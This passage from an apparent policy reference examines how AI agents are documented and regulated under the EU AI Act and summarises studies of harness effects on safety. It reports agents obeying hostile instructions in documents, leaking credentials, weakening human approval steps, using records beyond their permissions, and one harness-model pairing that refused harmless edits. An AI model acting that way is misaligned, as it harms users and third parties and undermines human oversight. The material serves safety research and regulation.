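Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a technical file before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. The file first describes the system's intended purpose, version, user interface and interactions with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. It then explains how the provider built the system. This part covers any third-party models or tools and how the provider integrated them, the architecture and main design choices, the data, the measures for human oversight and cybersecurity, and the test results, with dated and signed reports.

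The provider must also describe the system's limitations, its foreseeable unintended outcomes and the process for managing its risks. The file ends with records that continue after release, including changes to the system and a plan for monitoring it in use. It covers far more of the ways an agent could go wrong in use than the form for model providers does. To document the booking agent honestly, its provider would have to mention both the sub-agent and the rule that cancellations need no approval.

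But this still describes the system as its provider sells it. The deployer may connect it to other databases or widen its permissions, and the provider may never hear about it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that, on performance, the Act requires little of deployers beyond monitoring and keeping logs, although deployers may have the most control over an agent in use. A strict version of the view that only the deployed system can be documented would require the travel firm to add its own pages to the file.

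The required entry on accuracy suits agents badly. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider has to declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. That is reasonable for a system that recognises objects in photographs, since a tester can compare its answers with a labelled set. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates limited housing assistance. The agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and people can reasonably disagree about the right allocation, so there is no agreed set of correct answers to measure its accuracy against.

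Even a simple task can produce a misleading score. If the software company measured accuracy as the share of requests its agent completed, the Lisbon run would count as a success, because the customer had a July booking, the payment went through, and the sub-agent returned "completed". A useful metric would have to include harm to people outside the conversation, and the tester would have to think of those people before designing it.

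Article 15 also requires consistency and robustness. Consistency does not help much, because testers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time. Robustness, or stable behaviour under changing conditions, suits agents better, but the Act treats it narrowly, focusing on technical faults, backups and fail-safe plans. Gardhouse and colleagues mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that researchers found had colluded to raise margins at customers' expense. No part had broken, so a backup would not have helped. Article 9, on risk management, is more flexible because it requires the provider to keep reviewing risks throughout the system's life. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and some of the harm agents cause depends on circumstances the provider never foresaw.

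None of these requirements applies yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June 2026 to a law postponing them. The rules for the areas in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Act also exempts many systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly later. Agents change so often that few providers could rely on this exemption for long.

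### Behaviour that drifts

A technical file covers behaviour that the provider foresaw and tested, but an agent's behaviour can change without a new release. Nannini and colleagues treat choosing between documented tools, or looking up information during a task, as normal operation if the provider assessed it beforehand. They treat retraining the model on customers' conversations as more serious, because it alters the system that the provider assessed. The hardest case is unplanned drift. An agent that keeps a memory between sessions may slowly change its habits, or it may combine its tools in a new way. For example, the booking agent might learn from its stored notes that it finishes sooner when it cancels the old stay before confirming the new one.

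The Act has a concept for important changes, called substantial modification. It means a change after release that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues use this concept to argue that some agents cannot lawfully be high-risk systems at all. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

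1. The provider of a high-risk agent must be able to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and its assessment covers only behaviour within certain limits.
2. If the agent moves outside those limits, the provider may need to assess it again.
3. To know whether this has happened, the provider must be able to distinguish real drift from the ordinary variation between one run and the next.
4. It cannot do so unless it can reconstruct which tools, memories and rules the agent had at a given time.
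5. A provider that cannot reconstruct them therefore cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring.

Nannini and colleagues described this in April 2026 as the current legal position. Since the postponement, it is better read as a warning about December 2027. The last step is the weakest, because Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and systems that are "as resilient as possible" to errors. A court might therefore accept careful monitoring even if the provider could not explain every change. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules does not settle the matter, because its test for modified software was designed for separate updates, and slow drift does not happen on a particular date.

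A strict reading would also exclude many agents. The paper says that researchers do not yet have validated methods for evaluating agents that work together, so hardly any provider of such a system could currently prove that the system's behaviour had stayed within the assessed limits. Lawmakers may not have meant to keep all of these systems out of recruitment or education. Still, the argument shows that a provider needs to know what its agent consisted of at earlier dates. The paper proposes saving versioned snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original tests, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set threshold. It cites a study by Rath, which found that drift in multi-agent systems is measurable but does not grow at a constant rate. A provider that checks only every few months could miss a sudden change.

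### A one-page document for the booking agent

The Act would not require a file for the booking agent, but the software company could write a short one anyway. The example below describes the agent as it was before the cancellation in Lisbon. All of its details, including the test figures, are invented. "No" in the last column marks a line that no model document could supply.

| Line | Entry | Could a model document supply it? |
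|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finds, books, moves and cancels stays for the travel firm's customers | No |
| Model | Name and version of the model company's model, fixed since 3 March | In part: the model's details, but not which version this agent uses |
| Known model weakness | Sometimes picks the wrong record when names match | Yes, if the model company tested for it |
| Tools and sub-agents | Payment company's tool; reservations firm's sub-agent | No |
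| Permissions | Can charge the customer's card; can search and cancel any booking the reservations firm holds | No |
| Approval | Customer approves payments; nobody approves cancellations | No |
| Actions that cannot be undone | Cancelling a stay with no refund | No |
| Data passed on | Name, city and dates go to the sub-agent; the conversation does not | No |
| People affected | The travel firm's customers, and any other traveller with a stay managed by the reservations firm | No |
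| Tests of the whole agent | 200 trial runs, 6 with two guests of the same name; wrong stay cancelled in 1 of those 6 | No |
| Emergency stop | The travel firm's duty manager can suspend cancellations | No |
| Not known | Which model the sub-agent runs on, and whether it checks who owns a booking | No |
| When to test again | New model version, tool or permission; any change to the sub-agent's card | No |

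A reader needs no knowledge of machine learning to see the danger in four of these lines taken together: the agent can cancel any booking, nobody approves the cancellation, some cancellations are final, and the people affected include strangers. The model company could not have written any of them, however thorough its testing, because it did not know the travel firm existed.

The table also shows why "only" is too strong. The software company learned about the problem with matching names from the model company. Without that warning, it might not have included two guests with the same name in its trials, and six runs are too few to estimate an error rate in any case. The model company could have tested thousands of such pairs and given the result to every customer. A good system document needs this sort of information from the model company. It also needs information from the reservations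 firm, which is missing here, as the table's line on unknowns shows.

### Systems that change weekly and number in the millions

The most common objection is practical. There are a few dozen important model providers, but anyone with a modest budget can connect a model to some tools, so there may soon be millions of agents. Many change every week as their builders edit prompts, add tools or switch models. Careful documentation would be out of date before anyone had read it, and paying for it would leave small companies with less money for testing. It is also unclear how to count the systems. Nannini and colleagues point out that an orchestrator with three sub-agents could count as one system or four, depending on whether the sub-agents are also placed on the market separately.

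Much of the document already exists in another form. The harness has to store the list of tools, the permissions and the approval rules in order to run, and software can export them whenever someone changes a setting. The snapshots that Nannini and colleagues recommend for detecting drift would also serve this purpose. In the example above, these records could keep the lines on the model version, tools, permissions and approval up to date with almost no extra work. They could not identify who might be hurt or replace new trials, which take the most work.

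Not every change calls for that work. Changing the agent's greeting, for example, does not affect who can lose a booking, but letting it cancel bookings does. Annex IV lets a provider of a high-risk system describe planned changes in advance, and the Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification. The difficult changes are those that look minor but are not. If the software company switches to a newer version of the model, only one line of its document changes, but the agent may behave differently in every task. The company would have to repeat at least some of its trials, depending partly on what the model company had disclosed about the new version.

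Many agents are copies of the same product with different settings, which makes their large number less daunting. A provider could write the common part of the document once and leave each deployer to fill in the lines on permissions, connected systems and affected people. This works reasonably well for a travel firm that buys a finished agent, but less well for a business that builds its own from free software and five outside tools, because that business would have to write the whole document and may have nobody who knows how.

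Regulators could not read all these documents. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, and a German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for the national authority. But the Act does not depend on them doing so. The provider of a high-risk system keeps its technical file for ten years and hands it over on request, so an authority can concentrate on complaints, accidents and spot checks. A careless or dishonest file may therefore go unnoticed until someone is harmed.

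## Tests of how far the surrounding software changes a model's safety

A software company could learn most of what it needs to know from one good document about a model if the model were about equally safe in every harness, but it would have to test its own product if safety varied widely between them. Researchers have begun to measure this variation by running the same models on the same tasks in different harnesses. The harness's effect depends on the risk being tested. Two of three harnesses that only changed how models answered questions made little difference on average. One model's rate of successful attacks changed more than fourfold between harnesses that let models act on files and services.

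### Six models answering questions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested the February 2026 versions of six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The study covers 60,112 scored answers to four sets of questions. One set tests for social bias, another for repeating common misconceptions, and a third for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user expresses. The last tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones.

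Each model answered every question directly and then through three harnesses. In the ReAct harness, the model could reason in steps and use a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the question. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, and the first copy could then revise it once. In the map-reduce harness, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate copies, called workers, each answered one, and a final copy combined their answers.

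Gringras decided in advance to treat differences within 2 percentage points as negligible. Across all models and question sets, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct and 75.0% under the multi-agent harness. Map-reduce lowered the figure to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

The two small differences support the view that a model can be documented on its own, but the averages hide some large changes. Under the multi-agent harness, models did slightly better on bias questions that had no answer in the passage, but their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer. A follow-up experiment points to the critic's instructions as a possible cause, and suggests that a few sentences in a harness can affect results more than its architecture. A chain of four calls with mild instructions changed accuracy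 on the bias questions by no more than 4 points for any model. The same four calls with forceful instructions to look for bias cut accuracy by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 points for Mistral, largely because models answered "cannot be determined" too often.

### The missing answer options

Three of the four question sets are multiple choice, and map-reduce usually lost the options when it split the question. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs. The input to the splitting step included the options in 75 of them, but no more than five workers at any position in the chain received them. The final copy received the whole question, but it had to choose an option using answers that the workers had usually written without the options.

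DeepSeek's rate of biased answers to ambiguous questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce. For example, if a passage mentions two men and a stolen phone but does not identify who took it, the correct option is "cannot be determined". A map-reduce worker that receives only the question "Who took the phone?" may well name one of the men.

To test this explanation, Gringras gave every worker the options and reran 200 of the bias and misconception questions on five models. The table shows each model's results in the main experiment and how much of its loss on those questions this change recovered.

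| Model | Change under map-reduce, all question sets (points) | Loss recovered by restoring the options | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Non-sycophantic answers, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | 91% | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | 66% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | 40% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | 63% | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | Not tested | No usable data | No usable data |
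| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | 0% | 11.0% | 29.8% |

Missing options seem to explain nearly all of the loss for Opus, but none of it for Llama 4, which had lost 7.5 points on these 200 questions. Restoring the options also changed the workers' prompts, so the cause of the remaining loss is unclear from this experiment. Gringras concludes that the 7.3-point drop is real for anyone who runs these tests through map-reduce, but that it does not straightforwardly mean the models became less safe. The distinction may not matter much to a company choosing a harness, and a model provider that tested only the bare model would have missed the problem either way.

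The sycophancy results are harder to explain. Opus lost 16.8 points under map-reduce and Llama 4 gained 18.8, although both answered the same questions. The average change across the five models with usable data was 0.4 points, so the average alone would suggest that map-reduce had no effect on sycophancy. Gringras suggests that some models copied the user's politics or opinions into the sub-questions. When they did, 74.6% of final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus did this on half of the questions and Llama 4 on a quarter. But copying cannot fully explain the differences, because DeepSeek did it most often and lost only 4.2 points.

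### How the question is asked

Gringras also put 220 questions to five models in two forms, once with answer options and once without. Removing the options raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 33.7% to 53.3% and the share of unbiased answers from 94.3% to 99.2%, but lowered the share of correct answers on a general knowledge test from 85.4% to 76.2%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers while an AI model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps can't be attributed to the wording alone.

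Changing the format also changed which of the five models was least sycophantic. It was GPT-5.2 with multiple-choice options, at 57.1%, and Opus without them, at 75.0%. A model card that reports only one format could therefore lead a buyer to choose the wrong model for a product that uses the other. Many popular safety tests are multiple choice, while most agents answer in free text.

The scoring method can matter just as much. An earlier version of the study identified refusals by searching for keywords. When Gringras replaced the keyword search with an AI judge, four of the five exploratory findings turned out to be false, reversed or exaggerated. Anyone comparing a model card with a test of a finished agent would first have to check that both used the same format and scoring.

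Gringras acknowledges the study's limits. Its harnesses are simple defaults with no outside tools, and even in the ReAct harness the models used a tool in only about a quarter of runs. Opus 4.6 helped build the testing software, which could have favoured it in subtle ways, although the loss under map-reduce was still 5.6 points with Opus excluded. The study did not test help with weapons, cyberattacks or deception. Because the models could do nothing beyond answering, it can show that a harness changes what a model says, but it did not test harmful actions, which are the worst mistakes a booking agent can make.

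### The same model under attack in three harnesses

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could take actions, using a benchmark of 128 cases. Each case gives an agent an ordinary task along with outside material, such as a document or web page, that contains a hostile instruction. The agent works in a sealed environment with simulated payments, messages and accounts. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hostile instruction, whether or not it also finishes the user's task.

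The researchers ran four models in three open-source harnesses, OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, and two more models in OpenClaw only. They ran every case three times in each of the 14 configurations. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7% of the time in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two. Attacks succeeded most often against Kimi K2.6 in all three harnesses, though in Hermes its rate was only 0.2 percentage points above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, too small a difference to rank the two.

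Recognising an attack did not always prevent it. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 identified a specific security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet more than half of the attacks still succeeded. In 59% of OpenClaw runs, the agent completed the user's task but also carried out the attack or let the hostile material alter its memory or settings. A provider that measured only task completion would have counted these runs as successes.

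It is less clear which features of the harnesses made the difference. Bai and colleagues compared individual runs and found, for example, that GLM-5.2 gave away login credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. They suggest that the harnesses differ in how they show the model where a text came from and who authorised it. But each harness combines many design choices, and the researchers did not vary them one at a time. Small differences between configurations may also be unreliable, because an AI model judged the runs. In a sample, it agreed with fixed rules 89.7% of the time about whether an attack had succeeded.

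### Splitting the variation between model and harness

Four models ran in all three harnesses, so we can estimate how much of the variation is associated with the model and how much with the harness. Bai and colleagues do not report this split. The estimates below are this reference's own descriptive arithmetic on their published attack rates.

| Attack success (%) | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes | Model's mean |
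|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| **Harness's mean** | 55.2 | 33.0 | 42.4 | 43.5 |

The method measures variation as squared distance from the overall mean of 43.5. The results below use unrounded means.

1. **Total variation.** Subtract 43.5 from each of the 12 rates, square the differences and add them up. The result is 5,372.
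2. **Model.** Subtract 43.5 from each model's mean, square the differences, add them up and multiply by three, since each model ran in three harnesses: 3 × (8.7² + 13.2² + 23.7² + 19.3²) ≈ 3,544.
3. **Harness.** Do the same with the harness means and multiply by four, since each harness ran four models: 4 × (11.7² + 10.5² + 1.1²) ≈ 995.
4. **Interaction.** Subtract both results from the total: 5,372 − 3,544 − 995 = 833.

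The model therefore accounts for about 66% of the variation, the harness for about 19% and their interaction for about 16% (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Interaction means that a pairing of model and harness does better or worse than expected from their separate averages. For GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw, the expected attack rate was 30.4 + 55.2 − 43.5, or about 42%, but the measured rate was 54.7%. Some of the interaction is chance, but probably only a small part, because repeated runs of the same configuration varied by only a few points.

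On these figures, the choice of model matters most, which is a reason to document models. But about a third of the variation can't be predicted from the model alone. These shares come from only four models and three harnesses, and a different selection could give quite different results.

They also cannot be compared with a much smaller figure from Gringras, who found that the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation. That figure is a share of the variation among individual answers, each of which is either safe or unsafe. Individual answers differ a great deal even when the model, harness and question set are the same, and those three factors left 77.6% of the variation unexplained. The choice of question set explained another 15.1%. The rates in the table above are averages over hundreds of runs, and averaging removed most of the variation among individual answers before the calculation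 began.

In Gringras's results, the model explained 1.5% of the variation, the harness 0.5% and their interaction another 0.5%. The harness therefore accounts for about a fifth of the combined 2.5%, which is close to the 19% from HarnessRisk. This is why the 0.5% is not proof that harnesses hardly matter. The similar shares don't show that the two studies agree, because Gringras measured bias, sycophancy and similar faults in answers, while HarnessRisk measured attacks on agents with tools.

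### Requests that become risky step by step

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) studies requests from the user, whereas the danger in HarnessRisk comes from outside material. Its benchmark has 157 chains of office tasks. In most of them, the user first requests harmless edits to files and later requests something risky, such as removing the human approval step from a company's release policy. The researchers counted a failure only if a file ended up in an unsafe state, regardless of what the agent said about it.

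In a basic harness with three file tools, the nine models failed 44.4% of the time overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. Even Haiku failed 80% of the time in scenarios about loss of control, where the requests would weaken human oversight.

The researchers then ran four of the models in commercial or widely used harnesses, and the results barely changed for three of them. Gemini failed 91.0% of the time in both Hermes and OpenClaw. GLM 5.1 failed 20.6% of the time in the basic harness, 21.8% in Hermes and 23.4% in OpenClaw. Haiku's failure rate rose from 20.5% to 24.4% in Claude Code. The view that a model can be documented on its own fits these results much better than it fits those of Bai and colleagues.

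The exception was GPT-5.3 Codex, whose failure rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8% when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. But it also almost stopped editing files there, even when the request was harmless. Bisconti and colleagues also calculate a score that is high only if an agent completes harmless edits and avoids unsafe ones, and GPT-5.3 Codex's score fell from 68.5% to 0.6%. Anyone documenting a system's safety should therefore also report how much useful work it does, since an agent that does nothing would have a failure rate of zero.

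The two studies' results may differ because the danger came from different sources. A harness can mark a web page as untrusted or limit what the agent does after reading one, which helps against hostile material. There is less reason to build a harness that treats the user as untrusted, so the response to a risky request depends mostly on the model. Neither study tested this explanation. Bisconti and colleagues also ran each chain only once per model, so differences of a few points between harnesses may be noise.

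Two models appear in both studies in the same version, but which one did better depends on the study. Kimi K2.6 was more vulnerable on average than DeepSeek-V4-Pro to hostile material, at 67.2% against 52.2%, but it failed less often on risky requests from the user, at 25.0% against 41.7%. A model document that gave a single grade for "agent safety" would mislead some of its readers whichever test it used.

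### Several models working together

The experiments described so far used one model per agent, although some ran several copies of it. Many real agents combine different models, often because a cheaper one can do the routine reading. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested how this affects safety in Claude Code and Codex. Each agent had to answer 180 questions about invented facts from a folder of files. The folder held the true record and forged material that contradicted it but showed signs of forgery that a careful reader could notice.

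| Wrong answers out of 180 | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model with weaker sub-agent | Strong model with equally strong sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a forged note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, a forged note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The strong models almost never fell for these forgeries when they read the files themselves. When a weaker sub-agent read the files for them, the combined system made many more mistakes. An equally strong sub-agent added almost no errors, so delegation alone was not the cause. In the case with several forgeries, where Wang and Mannby could also read the sub-agent's reports, only 96 of 180 reports mentioned the signs of forgery, so the orchestrator often had to decide without that evidence.

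The paper's title slightly overstates its results. With several forgeries, the combined system made far fewer mistakes than the weaker model alone. Some other forgeries fooled the strong models working alone, and with one type the strong model in Codex gave the wrong answer 172 times out of 180. The effect is therefore limited to deceptions that the strong model would have caught and the weaker one would not. The effect was also fairly easy to reduce. In a smaller test, requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record cut the errors from 15 in 40 to 3 in 40, and a warning that the files might be unreliable cut them to 1 in 40.

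A company that builds both agents can apply such fixes, but the software company in the invented Lisbon case does not know which model the reservations firm's sub-agent uses. It cannot learn from its own model's documentation whether the sub-agent is using a weaker model to do the reading.

In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) test something closer to the Lisbon accident, because their tasks need no attacker. They wrote 210 ordinary requests in areas such as finance, healthcare and e-commerce, and included plausible-looking records that the agent had no permission to use. They then ran single agents and teams in ten harness configurations and logged every tool call, every record opened and every message between agents. Task completion was a poor guide to whether the agent had stayed within its permissions. Most violations involved opening the wrong resources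 or passing information to the wrong agent, and working in teams created more ways for this to happen. An agent that cancelled the other Keller's booking would fail this kind of test even if its final message looked correct.

Theory also supports testing agents in combination. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden goal that neither could reach alone. For example, one agent might be able to read medical appointments but not send messages outside the clinic, while another can send messages but not read appointments. Separate tests would correctly find that neither agent can leak a patient's records, but together they can. The proof needs only three capabilities, in this case reading, sending and leaking. It shows that checking each agent separately can never rule out such combinations, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.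 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises deployers to test how their agents behave together, even if someone has already judged each one safe.

### What a model document can predict

A model document seems most useful as a warning about models that perform badly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite failed more than 90% of the time in every harness that Bisconti and colleagues tried, and Kimi K2.6 came last in all three harnesses in HarnessRisk. Llama 4 became much less sycophantic under map-reduce but was still the most sycophantic of the five models. A buyer who avoided these models because of poor results in one harness would have had little reason to regret that choice in another harness, at least for the same kind of risk.

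Good results carry over less reliably. Suppose a company plans to run GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw and reads that attacks on the model succeed 12.6% of the time in Nanobot. The other three models were on average 15.6 percentage points more vulnerable in OpenClaw than in Nanobot, so the company might adjust its estimate to about 28%. The measured rate in OpenClaw was 54.7%, nearly twice that. Better documentation of the model and the harness separately would not have closed this gap, because it arose from the combination of the two.

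None of these experiments measured whether a model can design a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, so they do not refute the argument that testing in a strong enough harness sets an upper limit on such dangerous abilities. The tests with tools that the Code of Practice requires are for systemic risks, while these experiments concern more ordinary failures, such as biased answers, leaked credentials and edits to the wrong file. To assess these ordinary failures, a company needs results from something close to its own product.

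### A scorecard for each configuration

Gringras proposes a way to put such results into model cards. The Scaffold Safety Scorecard has three parts:

- **A table of safety rates**, with a row for each kind of risk and a column for each configuration, including the bare model.
- **A "number needed to harm"** for each harness, which is the number of requests that produce one more failure than the bare model would. The formula is 1 divided by the difference between the two safety rates.
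- **A record of the method**, stating whether the testers registered their plans in advance, whether the scorers knew which configuration they were scoring, how well different scorers agreed, and whether the results held up under other reasonable ways of analysing them.

The sycophancy row for Opus 4.6 would show 49.0% for the bare model, 47.2% for ReAct, 50.2% for the multi-agent harness and 32.2% for map-reduce. The number needed to harm for map-reduce would be 1 ÷ 0.168, or about 6. This number is easier to grasp than a change in percentage points, but the formula ignores the direction of the change. Llama 4, which improved by 18.8 points, would get a 5 and look worse than Opus unless the scorecard labelled the change as an improvement.

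The scorecard deliberately has no overall grade. Gringras estimated how well a model's overall score would hold up with different harnesses and question sets, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.25, but the data were compatible with anything from 0 to 0.88, a range too wide to support a decision about whether to release a product.

Gringras would also require developers to report results both with and without answer options, and to test any model meant for agents in at least one harness that splits up tasks. Auditors would have to check whether safety instructions reach the sub-agents, which is how the missing answer options were found. Gringras says no AI developer has yet adopted the scorecard, and has published the software so that others can add their own harnesses and tests.

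A model company could fill in columns for a few common harnesses, but the software company would have to add the column for its booking agent itself. It would also have to add a row for how often the agent changes someone else's booking, which none of the four question sets covers. With 128 cases run three times each, as in HarnessRisk, each new configuration takes 384 runs. A company with one product could manage that, but a model company could not do it for every customer.

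## The view that duties should be shared along the supply chain

An agent's risks depend on its model, its harness and how the two work together, so no company in the supply chain can assess all of them alone. Some lawyers and researchers conclude that regulators should divide the duties, with each company doing the checks it can and giving the others the information they need for theirs. The AI Act partly adopts this idea for high-risk systems. It names one company as the provider but requires others to help.

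### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay. People normally blame someone who both helped to cause a harm and was at fault, for instance by being careless. When many people build a system, the person whose action led directly to the harm may have done nothing careless, while someone else made the careless decision much earlier. Nissenbaum worried that nobody would then answer for the harm, although several people had contributed to it.

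In the invented Lisbon case, each company can point to another's part in the cancellation. The reservations firm's sub-agent cancelled the stranger's stay, but it was following an instruction from the software company's harness. The model had proposed that instruction, but the model company can reply that it never decided which actions needed a person's approval.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, point to risks that a supplier keeps confidential, risks that it has created without noticing, and risks that arise only when several suppliers' parts run together. A duty to share information helps with the confidential risks but not with risks that nobody has found yet, and finding those that come from interaction requires testing the assembled agent. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise argue that disclosure duties do not adequately address responsibility split among many companies.

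Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, want regulators to consider the whole "risk chain" for a particular use, which includes the ordinary rules and institutions that can limit harm as well as the AI. For hotel bookings, that might mean a rule that guests get a message and a day to object before anyone cancels their stay. Such a rule would have protected the other Keller whichever company was at fault, and it would protect guests equally well from a careless human clerk.

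### Dividing the duties

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes four principles for dividing duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Under the control principle, a company answers for what it can design or change. Under foreseeability, a duty falls on whoever could reasonably have expected and prevented the harm. Benefit concerns who profits from the activity, and capability who has the skill and money to make it safer.

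Teichmann uses control to explain much of the AI Act. Model providers choose the architecture, the training data and the built-in safeguards, so they have duties before release. Deployers choose who uses a system, what it is used for, and whether a person can step in, so they have duties during use. Control also explains the lighter rules for open-source models, because a developer that has published a model's weights no longer controls what others do with them. But the developer did control the decision to publish, and could foresee that somebody would remove the safeguards, which is a reason for giving it more duties.

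The principles also conflict over Lisbon. Control supports assigning duties to the software company, which wrote the approval rule. Foreseeability at least as strongly supports assigning them to the reservations firm, which knew that its system held many agencies' bookings together. The model company probably has the most money and expertise, and all of them earn something from the service. The principles give a good reason for each company to have some duty, but they don't determine how much, or which principle should take priority when two conflict.

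Sharing also carries a danger of its own. Both the software company and the reservations firm could have checked who owned the June booking, and each might have assumed that the other would. Reed and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty. They would divide responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, but the regulated business that uses the AI would remain the main responsible party. A workable scheme probably has to go further and name one company for each check. For the booking agent, it might look like this:

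| Company | Check it would do | What it would pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Test how often the model picks the wrong record when names match | The error rate, and a warning if a new version changes it |
| Software company | Test the whole agent, and require approval for cancellations | Permissions and known errors, to the travel firm; wrong cancellations, to the model company and the reservations firm |
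| Reservations firm | Refuse to cancel a stay for an agency that did not sell it | Its cancellation rules, and notice before they change |
| Travel firm | Watch for wrong cancellations, and suspend the function if they occur | Customers' complaints, to the software company |

The reservations firm is responsible for the ownership check because it holds the record. The software company could add its own check, but that would not excuse the reservations firm from doing one. The payment company gets no new duty, since its part worked correctly.

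### Becoming the provider of someone else's system

No law imposes this scheme on the booking agent, because the AI Act does not treat travel booking as high-risk. For systems that are high-risk, Article 25 sets out who counts as the provider and who has to help. A company that did not build a system can become its provider in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. In this case only, the Act allows a contract to allocate the duties differently.
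- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose systems.

Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that distributors, importers and deployers can all take on a provider's duties in this way. The change of purpose matters most for agents, because an agent that can do almost any office task is easy to repurpose. Suppose the software company also sells a general office agent, and the travel firm starts using it to rank job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the travel firm would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to write the technical file for an agent it did not build.

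It could not do so without help, and the Act's original text already required the first provider to cooperate closely and supply the necessary information and technical access. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), made this duty more specific. Under the amended Article 25(2), published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, the first provider must, where relevant:

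- supply technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets a high-risk provider's requirements;
- tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes;
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

In exchange, the first provider stops being the provider of that system. The duty to report known failures may be the most useful of the three for agents. If the software company had seen its office agent confuse two people with the same name, it would have to tell the travel firm, which could then test for the same mistake among job applicants. But the duty covers only failures that the software company knows about, so a company that tested very little would have little to report.

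The first provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The amendment broadened this exemption on its face, since the old wording mentioned only the handover of documentation and the new wording also mentions cooperation. The exemption is fair to a company that never wanted its product used near recruitment and priced it accordingly. However, it also lets a company avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms of use, and a cautious legal department would do that for every product. The travel firm would then have a provider's full duties but no right to the information it needs to perform them. Its only lawful course might be not to use the agent for recruitment, which is presumably what the software company intended. A firm that did so anyway would be the one least able to make the agent safe.

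Article 25 does not apply yet because the Council of the EU (2026) and the Parliament postponed it, along with other rules for high-risk systems.

### Suppliers of tools and components

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of open general-purpose models are not. The requirement may be awkward to apply to open models, because a company can download one without ever dealing with its developer.

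*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) is the most detailed study of this provision. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, published it in June. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project, although CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents. The study analyses the law using three illustrative supply chains, so it shows where the rules are hard to apply but not how often real companies have difficulty with them.

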